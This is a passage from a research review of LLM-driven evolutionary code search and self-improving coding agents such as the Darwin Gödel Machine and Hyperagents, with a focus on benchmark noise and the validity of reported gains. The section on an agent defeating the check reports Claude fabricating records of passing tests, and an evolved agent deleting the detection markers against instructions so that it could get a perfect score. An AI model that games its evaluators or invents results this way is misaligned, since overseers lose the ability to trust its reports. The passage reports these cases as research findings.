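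Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, almost twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching within the old one. Restricting a search worsened the results. All three methods stopped at 2.514 when circles in the packing problem were limited to a radius of 0.1.

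This makes ties hard to interpret. If every method reaches the best answer that a formulation allows, the problem is too easy to show which method searches better. But better search also can't improve the result until the formulation changes, and in all these systems a person makes that change. Gideoni and colleagues therefore describe current systems as having only a confined form of open-endedness. AlphaEvolve can generate new ways to search for a function, but it doesn't expand the class of functions being searched.

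Expert advice in the prompt can also make one method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing makes several suggestions, such as putting larger circles near the centre and using a particular optimisation library. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this advice, compared with one run without it. Both simple methods did worse with the advice than without it, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's designers wrote it to correct their own system's typical mistakes.

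Mathematicians who have worked with AlphaEvolve also describe this dependence on people. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Tao wrote with three colleagues, covers 67 problems and notes that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, can determine whether the search finds an improvement or gets stuck. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

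### What changes during a run

Final scores don't show whether a search found a new algorithm or only better settings for an old one. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded every program, prompt and score in 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used five language models and four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems.

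The most common edits changed numerical settings. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer, such as adding an outside software library, making the program faster, or changing its overall design. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 runs. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since short lines of code recur in most programs, but it suggests that these searches often try the same thing twice, despite having an archive.

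The lineages were also short. The best program was typically only six steps from the starting program in a mathematical run and four in a contest run, so most iterations went into branches that didn't lead to it. Those few steps may still have mattered, but they leave little room for long chains of stepping stones. AlphaEvolve's chain for matrix multiplication was longer, at 15 mutations.

To separate the effect of new designs from that of better settings, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical settings. They used Bayesian optimisation, the method that the damaged robots used to find a gait, with only 24 trials per program. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 programs for which they made the comparison, the tuned score matched or beat the best score from the whole run. The most extreme case was placing points in a triangle,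 where the full run reached 0.521 and tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

On mathematical tasks, much of what evolution does late in a run seems to be slow tuning of a program's settings, which a standard method can do faster. The earlier part still matters because it produces the program to tune. An obvious improvement would be to let evolution propose designs and leave their settings to an optimiser.

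Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 cases where a run had found a new best program and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but its programs typically reached about 76% of the original's score. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible from the same prompt, but that depends on how good the parent program was, because a program with 76% of the new score could still be worse than its parent.

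### The best of eighty equal agents

In pure mathematics, a score is usually exact, so a result such as a packing of 26 circles doesn't need to be retested on new data. But when the search produces an agent that answers questions, its score depends partly on luck, which inflates the winner's score.

Suppose a search produces 80 agents that can each solve 40% of tasks, and scores each one on 60 tasks. The standard error of a score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.063, or about 6 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is typically about 2.4 standard errors above the average, so the top agent would score about 55%. On 60 fresh tasks, it would score about 40%. A graph of the best score so far would rise during the search, even though no agent was better than the first. With 600 tasks per agent, the top score would be about 45%.

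Agents in a real search differ in ability, but noise can still hide most of the difference. If their true abilities varied around 40% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner of the 60-task test would score about 57% on it but have a true ability of about 43%. Selection would have found a better-than-average agent, but the apparent gain would be more than five times the real one.

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when they used search to design scaffolds, the prompts and control code that turn a model into an agent. The scaffolds had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each method scored its candidates by asking the 30 questions from 2024 three times each, and the researchers tested the winners on questions from 2025. The scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, from an older system called ADAS and from independent sampling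 all scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer dropped only about 5 points.

The 2025 questions were probably somewhat harder, which would explain the first 5 points. Picking the best of many noisy scores could explain the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take over 60 evaluations of each question to reduce the standard deviation of a score to half a point. With only three evaluations of each question, the standard deviation would be about 2 points, so the best-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it was.

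When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, the scores on the 2024 questions fell too, which supports this explanation because those questions hadn't changed. The apparent differences between the methods also disappeared. In a single run of each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the scaffold from independent sampling, and simple majority voting did better than both on the 2025 questions.

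Their remedy is to score all candidates with a few repetitions, then retest the most promising ones with more. Independent sampling with this second test found a scaffold that held up on the 2025 questions and did about as well as taking a majority vote over ten answers. Even with more repetitions, a scaffold can still happen to suit the 30 questions used in the search. Both problems affect any search that picks agents by their scores on a small benchmark, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code.

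Pelleriti and colleagues found similar issues in the programming contests. They scored programs from 30 combinations of run and problem on the contests' private tests, which the search hadn't used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning their public scores rose without a matching private gain. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

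### When the evaluator is consistently wrong

More repetitions don't help if an evaluator makes the same mistake every time. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes. These codes spread information over many unreliable quantum bits. A code's distance is the smallest number of bits that an undetected harmful error can affect, so a larger distance gives better protection.

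Calculating the distance exactly is slow, so the first three searches used a quick estimate that can be too high but never too low. The search first converged on a family of codes that can store a lot of information but have a distance of only 2, which makes them nearly useless. For one of these codes, the estimate was still 14 after 1.5 million trials. An exact method found the true distance of 2 in under a second, and the researchers added that method to the later searches.

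With careful checking, the system found 465 codes for about $400 in language model fees. Some have combinations of size, capacity and distance not in earlier catalogues. But some of the new codes are just copies of smaller ones placed side by side, and none of the others beat the best earlier code of the same size on the usual overall measure.

### Do archives pay at larger budgets?

Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold for much larger budgets. They point out that $20 is already more than the $12 ShinkaEvolve's designers spent on circle packing. They also cite Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems.

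A supporter of evolution can answer that independent sampling has an early advantage because it tries many different ideas at once, while an archive needs time to become useful. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) offers some support. It evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services, running each method ten times with 64 proposals per run. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. Ten runs per method is a better design than a single run per problem, but the study covers only one application and compares evolution only with prompting that ignores earlier programs.

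The searches for quantum codes give limited evidence about the effect of archive size. A search with room for 100 programs ran for 251 iterations and found no code that the other searches had missed. A search with the same three language models but room for 1,000 programs ran for 500 iterations and added 145 descriptions of codes, many of which were equivalent. The second search also ran twice as long, so the difference can't all be attributed to the larger archive. In its last 275 or so iterations, the best score improved only once, by 1.2%. The larger archive may have helped the search collect more kinds of code without helping it keep improving the best score.

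*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open evolutionary system, beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, and equaled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine. This shows that the design of an evolutionary system matters, but not that evolution beats sampling, because all the systems compared were evolutionary.

Comparisons at a single budget may be unreliable in either direction. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five common tasks, varying both the number of separate starts and the number of iterations per start. The ranking of the methods changed with the budget. On one task, the method that ranked worst with one start was the best with forty. On another, the best number of iterations was well below what researchers usually use, so the money would have been better spent on new starts.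 The $20 test also compares methods at one budget, although Gideoni and colleagues estimated how the methods would have compared at smaller ones.

Simpler methods also keep doing well. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten new records for $28, using a single script that keeps only its best program and asks the model to improve it. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports better results than repeated sampling, evolution or further training from a method that leaves the model fixed and changes only the program. Both methods build on earlier work, so neither is independent sampling. Their results suggest that building on a good program helps a lot, and that keeping a large, varied collection of weaker ones may help much less.

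Few researchers have directly tested whether evolution adds anything to sampling. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget. For AlphaEvolve, the most useful experiment would keep the model, prompts, evaluator and total budget the same, but replace the database with the single best program so far. If the version with the database repeatedly did better, and its winning programs descended from ones that had initially scored poorly, that would be good evidence that weak programs can serve as stepping stones to better ones.

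## The Darwin Gödel Machine

The searches in the previous section can improve almost any program that can be scored, including the scaffold that turns a language model into a coding agent. If the agent edits its own scaffold, a successful edit might also make it better at making the next one. The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models, and its best-known formal version relied on proof instead of testing.

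### From proof to testing

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part acts in the world and collects rewards. The other searches for rewrites of the program and proofs that they are worthwhile. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, it makes the rewrite. The rewrite can change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

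If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search for rewrites. Suppose rewrite A would bring a total reward of 110, but further searching would lead to rewrite B and a total of 130. Then A does not beat leaving the code alone, so a sound proof system cannot prove that it does, and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

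However, the Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also lack the time to find many of the proofs that do exist. Ten years later, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that the Gödel machine "remains to be implemented". The paper proposed judging changes by their observed effect on performance, and warned that a deceptive environment could make such changes useless.

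Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Nobody has axioms for proving how a language model will respond to a new tool. For example, a helpful-sounding testing tool may confuse a model it wasn't designed for. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore makes the change and tests the result. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

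### The loop

The DGM starts with one simple agent. Its foundation model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with weights that never change. Its scaffold has two tools, one that runs commands and one that views, creates or overwrites files, but only as whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The DGM picks an agent from the archive, favouring high scores and few children.
2. *Diagnose a weakness.* OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
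3. *Edit the code.* The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. *Test the child.* On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs, the child first gets 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets another 50. If it solves more than 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two agents so far, it gets 140 more.
5. *Update the archive.* Every child that runs and can still edit code goes in, whatever its score.

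An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is its number of working children. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Share of tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

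The best agent has already been a parent four times, so the DGM will probably try the second best. Even the weakest agent might become a parent. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it counts an agent's children and doesn't compare behaviour, so the archive could fill with near-identical agents. Novelty search and MAP-Elites would prevent this.

An agent can change its own prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive, or the instructions to o1. Relying on o1 limits how far the DGM is improving itself, because o1 decides what to change and the agent only makes the change. The instructions to o1 also contain advice from the researchers, such as keeping tools general and not forcing the agent to use them. Zhang and colleagues say that nothing fundamental prevents the agents from doing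 their own diagnosis. Hyperagents, a later system, makes more of the improvement procedure editable.

### What eighty iterations produced

After 80 iterations, the score on the SWE-bench tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate search used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 shorter exercises in six programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

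The full Polyglot result gives an estimate of the gain on tasks not used in the search. The best agent solved 19 of the 50 search tasks and about 69 of all 225, which means about 50 of the other 175, or 29%. The first agent solved about 14% of those 175. The best agent's 38.0% on the search tasks was probably somewhat lucky, as expected when selecting the highest of several noisy scores, but the success rate on the unused tasks still roughly doubled.

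The 50.0% score on SWE-bench was not checked on held-out tasks, because the search used all 200 tasks to rank its best agents. The 30-point rise is too large to be luck, but the tasks cover only three of the benchmark's 12 software projects, and about three-quarters of them come from one, the web framework Django.

Six edits led to the best SWE-bench agent:

- It checks that its solution changes the source code and not just the tests, and otherwise tries again.
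- It can view part of a file.
- It can replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file.
- It summarises older messages when the conversation gets too long for the model.
- It writes up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and keeps the best.
- It shows its earlier solutions and their test results to the model before the next attempt.

These are sensible changes, but an experienced engineer would probably have thought of most of them. Two add ordinary editing functions that the first agent lacked, because Zhang and colleagues had kept it simple to make improvement easy to see. OpenHands, an agent that people built around the same Claude model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The DGM therefore caught up with human designers using the same model, but did not overtake them.

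The last two edits also make the agent use more compute on each task. A useful comparison would give the first agent a normal file editor and the same number of attempts. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites an evaluation in which automatically evolved scaffolds sometimes failed to beat such simple methods and could overfit severely.

The winning lineage includes two dips, at iterations 4 and 56, where a child scored below its parent but had a descendant that beat every earlier agent. These children look like stepping stones, but the dips could also be noise. A score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so a child can easily score a few points below its parent without being worse. Retesting both on more tasks would show whether the dips were real.

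### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions. In the first, the original agent makes every edit, so the agent doing the editing never improves. The second has no archive and always edits the latest working agent. The third, which they call greedy, always edits the best agent so far.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
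| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak baseline because it always builds on the latest agent, even when the last edit made that agent worse. The greedy version is a fairer test of whether stepping stones help, because it keeps good work, as the DGM does, but never returns to a weaker agent. It finished about 10 points behind the DGM on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot.

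These differences come from very few runs. The DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the first two reduced versions cost about $10,000. All three ran for the same number of iterations, but the DGM probably cost more because its stronger agents were more expensive to run and qualified for more tests. Sixty tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot and $350 on SWE-bench, so Zhang and colleagues could repeat the Polyglot search. Three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The reduced versions scored well below that range, but it is hard to know how much of the gap was luck without repeated runs of those versions too.

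### Does the gain transfer?

Zhang and colleagues also tried the evolved scaffolds with other models and on the other benchmark. The table includes the original pairings for comparison.

| Search benchmark | Test benchmark | Model | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
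| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best evidence that the improvements transfer is the SWE-bench agent's score on Polyglot, a benchmark that played no part in its search. It scored twice as high as the first agent and nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. In another test, a search that used only Python tasks also produced large gains in other programming languages.

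Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. A rise from 20.0% to 24.5% on 200 tasks means 49 solved instead of 40. If one treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.245 × 0.755/200) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points, so the gain is only about one standard error. Both agents faced the same tasks, which could make the comparison more precise. If the evolved agent solved the original 40 plus nine more, that would be good evidence of improvement. If it gained 20 and lost 11, it could easily be chance. The two totals alone can't settle it.

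The improvements found on SWE-bench seem fairly general, but those found on Polyglot mostly helped o3-mini. With either Claude model, the Polyglot agent gained only about three tasks out of 225, which is well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe the gains as consistent across benchmarks and models.

### Does a better coder make better changes to itself?

The DGM scores agents on coding, not on their ability to improve agents. The design relies on the assumption that self-modification will improve along with coding, since editing an agent is a coding task. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a web page by Sakana AI, which developed the system with Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, presents this link as a finding.

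The assumption is reasonable for the agents' part of the job, which is to implement a written proposal, much as they would fix an issue in a SWE-bench project. Finding good proposals is a different skill, and it can't improve during the run because o1 and its instructions stay the same.

Some of the results support the assumption. In the full DGM, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. The original agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, so a tool that replaces a few lines probably kept many children from breaking. But this figure measures whether a child works, not whether it is better than its parent. In the version without an archive, agents did edit themselves, yet the figure was also only 32.5%.

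The result of the Polyglot search is harder to explain. In that search, o3-mini solved the exercises but Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents, so self-modification depends on how much the new scaffold helps Claude. By the paper's measure of coding ability, it barely helped, since Claude's Polyglot score rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, while o3-mini's more than doubled. Yet the version in which the original agent made every edit finished 10 points behind the full DGM on Polyglot. Either the coding score doesn't capture what made the later agents better editors, or the gap has another cause, such as luck.

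Letting the original agent make every edit is still the closest thing here to a direct test of whether the system got better at improving itself, and the result suggests that it did, somewhat. The result does not show that improvements kept making later ones easier, because one better editing tool early in the run could explain the same gap.

### A greedy search at a third of the cost

A month before the DGM paper, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) described a similar system with a simpler search. The best agent so far looks through the archive of earlier agents and results, decides what to improve without a separate diagnostic model, and edits its own code. The system ranks agents by giving half the weight to benchmark score and a quarter each to low cost and speed.

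The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work and o3-mini for some of the reasoning. It lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. The score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, a gain similar to the DGM's at about a third of the cost. The two systems started from different agents and used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The run does show that a search can make a large gain without going back to weaker agents, although Zhang and colleagues' greedy version did worse than the full DGM.

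The score rose unevenly, from 17% after two iterations to 47% after nine, then fell to 27% at the thirteenth before reaching 53% at the fourteenth. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, so the difference between 47% and 53% could easily be chance. The drop to 27% is less likely to be chance, so that edit probably made the agent worse. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the score rose only from 65% to 71%, which could also be chance. All these tasks were used to select the agents, so none of the gains was measured on held-out tasks.

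In a second experiment, the system tried to improve on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but it gained very little. The first agent averaged 76% across the two tests, while o3-mini alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 87% and 79%. The agent often passed the question straight to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps in some later versions interrupted a model that already reasoned well. They describe this as saturation, though the scaffold could add little from the start.

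A scaffold also helps little if the model is too weak for the task. Zhou let a frozen DeepSeek model rewrite its own scaffold for several text-based games. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on moderately difficult games but did not improve on NetHack, which was beyond the model's ability. Both results suggest that editing the scaffold helps most when the model can do the task but the existing scaffold limits its performance.

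### Better scaffolds and better models

In the transfer tests, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer 3.7 changed the first agent's score from 20.0% to 19.0% but raised the evolved agent's from 50.0% to 59.5%. The better model therefore helped only with the evolved scaffold. The scaffold made a bigger difference than the model in this small comparison, but only because the first scaffold was so basic, and the evolved one added nothing compared with OpenHands.

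Other systems improved quickly on the benchmark. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems passed 50% in late 2024 and 70% in late 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. New models account for much of this progress, but developers also improved their scaffolds. A DGM run that held its model fixed would soon have fallen behind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent fell short of the best proprietary systems even at the time.

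Changing what surrounds the model usually adds less when the starting system is already good. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists three later methods that changed an agent's memory, tools or context and started from about 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They added 1.4, 4.8 and 9.4 points.

Later versions of the DGM also have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives 56.7% and 78.3% for two of them on 60 tasks. Both used different models from the DGM's, so these scores don't show that the search improved. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison with another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both methods used the same Qwen model, the same first agent, and the same number of edits and tests, and the Mendel version performed better. This is evidence that its search method is better, but not that it gets better at making improvements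 with each round.

### Faults in the benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features not specified in the task. There may be more faulty tasks among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, also rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

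The second problem was that the models' training data contained some of the answers. The tasks come from public repositories, which AI developers often use as training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. The four tasks that the post gives as examples are all among the 200 that the DGM used.

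These faults weaken the DGM's result less than they weaken comparisons between models. The first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tasks, so a broken test or a memorised answer would affect both. A better scaffold might help the model use what it remembers, but that seems unlikely to explain a 30-point rise. OpenAI also tested much newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In comparisons between models, a newer one may score higher partly because its training data contained more of the answers. The rise from 50% to over 80% therefore probably overstates how much models improved at repairing software. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot, a less well-known benchmark, partly because its tasks were less likely to be in the training data.

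### The agent that defeated the check

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the test. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it wrote a detailed record of six passing tests that had never run. The false record became part of the conversation, and Sakana AI reports that the agent later treated its changes as tested.

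The researchers ran the DGM for 150 iterations to see whether it could stop its agents from imitating tool calls. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran, so the evaluator counted any markers in the model's own text as imitated calls. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to two points on each, one for having no imitated calls and another for using real tools throughout.

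One agent averaged 1.67 with a genuine partial solution, which included removing false tool results from the model's text. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two edits, but it had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

By score alone, this agent was the best of the run. The researchers caught the problem because the archive records every edit and they read the code. They had hidden the detection functions from the agents during self-editing, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions was not enough because they relied on markers in code that the agent could still change.

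The main SWE-bench search carried a similar risk, since o1 was shown the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. An agent could have raised its score by storing the answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and edits. The gains on Polyglot are also evidence against it, because stored SWE-bench answers would not help there.

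## Systems that also change how they improve: Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine

The DGM, a project led by Jenny Zhang, relied on fixed instructions for choosing each change and assumed that an agent that codes better will be better at modifying itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption is unlikely to hold outside coding, since an agent that learns to write better poetry hasn't necessarily become better at editing its own code. Their new system, first released in March 2026 and revised that November, drops the fixed instructions.

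### One program that edits itself

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent performs a task, such as reviewing a paper. The meta agent reads the code and results of earlier versions and can then change any part of the program, including itself. Both start out very simple. The task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the reply. The meta agent has a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier results and the number of iterations remaining.

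The loop around this program is the same as the DGM's except for the formula for choosing parents. The DGM's formula favoured agents that scored above a fixed midpoint of 50%. Here the midpoint is the average of the three best scores, so it rises as the archive improves.

A hyperagent cannot change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also cannot change how the system picks parents.

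### Results on code, papers and robots

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. On Polyglot, with the DGM's settings and 80 iterations, the new system's score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the DGM's had risen from 0.142 to 0.307. The new system gained slightly more but finished slightly lower. Making the meta agent editable brought no clear benefit in coding.

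The other main experiment covered two kinds of task in the same 100-iteration run. In one, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the rule that scores a simulated four-legged robot during training. During the search, the agent wrote rewards only for walking forward, but in the held-out test it has to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

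| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The robot result is a real held-out gain, though a small one over the human-written reward. That reward is based directly on height, so the robot stands as tall as it can, whereas the hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that trained it to jump.

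The rise on paper review from 0.0 to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks, because most of it could come from fixing the format of the answers. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so conferences had accepted about half of the papers, and random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.710 score, 0.590 to 0.750, also includes the human-written reviewer's score of 0.630.

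The zeros for the reduced versions have the same problem, because they may show only that those versions usually failed to fix the format. The robot scores are better evidence that editing the meta agent and keeping an archive both help.

The full system beat the original DGM and both reduced versions by statistically significant margins, but its lead over the hand-customised DGM was not significant. Five runs per method are too few to settle that comparison. In its exact form, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Zhang and colleagues used gives p < 0.05 on five pairs only if the test is one-sided and the same method scores higher in every pair, so it could easily miss a moderate real advantage. For now, the system seems to do about as well without manual customisation as a DGM that an engineer has adapted to the task.

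### Improvement@k

Task scores only show indirectly whether the meta agent got better at its job. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced improvement@k, which measures how much a meta agent can improve a given task agent in k attempts. For a meta agent M and a starting agent A,

imp@k(M, A) = max score(A′) − score(A),

where A′ ranges over the k agents that M generates from A and its descendants. M stays fixed throughout. In the experiments, the researchers picked the best A′ on validation tasks and scored it on separate test tasks, which stops lucky selection from inflating the result.

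If an early meta agent raises a starting agent's score from 0.10 to 0.25 in 50 attempts, its imp@50 is 0.15. If a later meta agent raises the same starting agent's score to 0.40 in 50 attempts, its imp@50 is 0.30, so it is the better improver on that task. This is the most direct test so far of whether a system gets better at making improvements, because only the meta agent changes, while the starting agent, task and number of attempts stay the same. The DGM's evidence was weaker because it compared only the final scores of whole searches.

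For the test, Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots and gave it a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then repeated the test, keeping only the evolved task agent or only the evolved meta agent and restoring the other to its original version.

| Evolved part carried over | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
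| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The worst run with an evolved meta agent did far better than the best run with neither part. Agents from the hand-customised DGM had a median of 0.0 on the same test. So the hyperagents had learned something about making improvements that was useful outside the tasks they evolved on.

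The evolved meta agents may have learned only fairly basic skills, though. The starting grader scored zero, again because of its output format, and they raised its score to just below the 0.670 of ProofAutoGrader, a human-written grader. The test shows that they can reliably turn a broken grader into a working one, which the first meta agent can't. In a separate run that started from ProofAutoGrader, a hyperagent with an evolved meta agent raised the test score to 0.700 after 200 iterations. Accuracy on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Zhang and colleagues report no matching run with the first meta agent, so it's unclear how much of this gain depended on using an evolved one.

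The head start also shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

Self-acceleration would require more than one step of this kind. If meta agents from iterations 25, 50 and 100 had steadily higher imp@50 on the same task, that would be good evidence of it. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a series, and they write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which they think may be due to the fixed tasks and evaluation. They also gave each method the same number of iterations, not the same amount of compute, so an evolved agent could make more model calls per iteration than its rivals.

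### What the meta agents added

Unlike the first meta agent, the evolved ones kept score histories and written notes. According to the notes from one run, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, while version 64 judged 61% correctly and was better balanced. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent attributed this to an overcorrection in version 65 and wrote explicit criteria for rejection. Other additions included a check for agents that give nearly every paper the same verdict.

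These habits are useful, but like most of the DGM's edits, they are ordinary engineering practice. A good control would start with a meta agent that people had already given a notebook and a score log. If its imp@50 matched that of the evolved meta agents, the search would have rediscovered good practice. If the evolved agents still scored higher, the search would have found something the designers had not thought of.

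Zhang and colleagues also let the agents edit the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, the agents soon came up with a version of a standard rule that adds a bonus for candidates with few children. Averaged over papers and robots, the final scores were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written one. None of these differences was significant.

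### Choosing parents by their descendants

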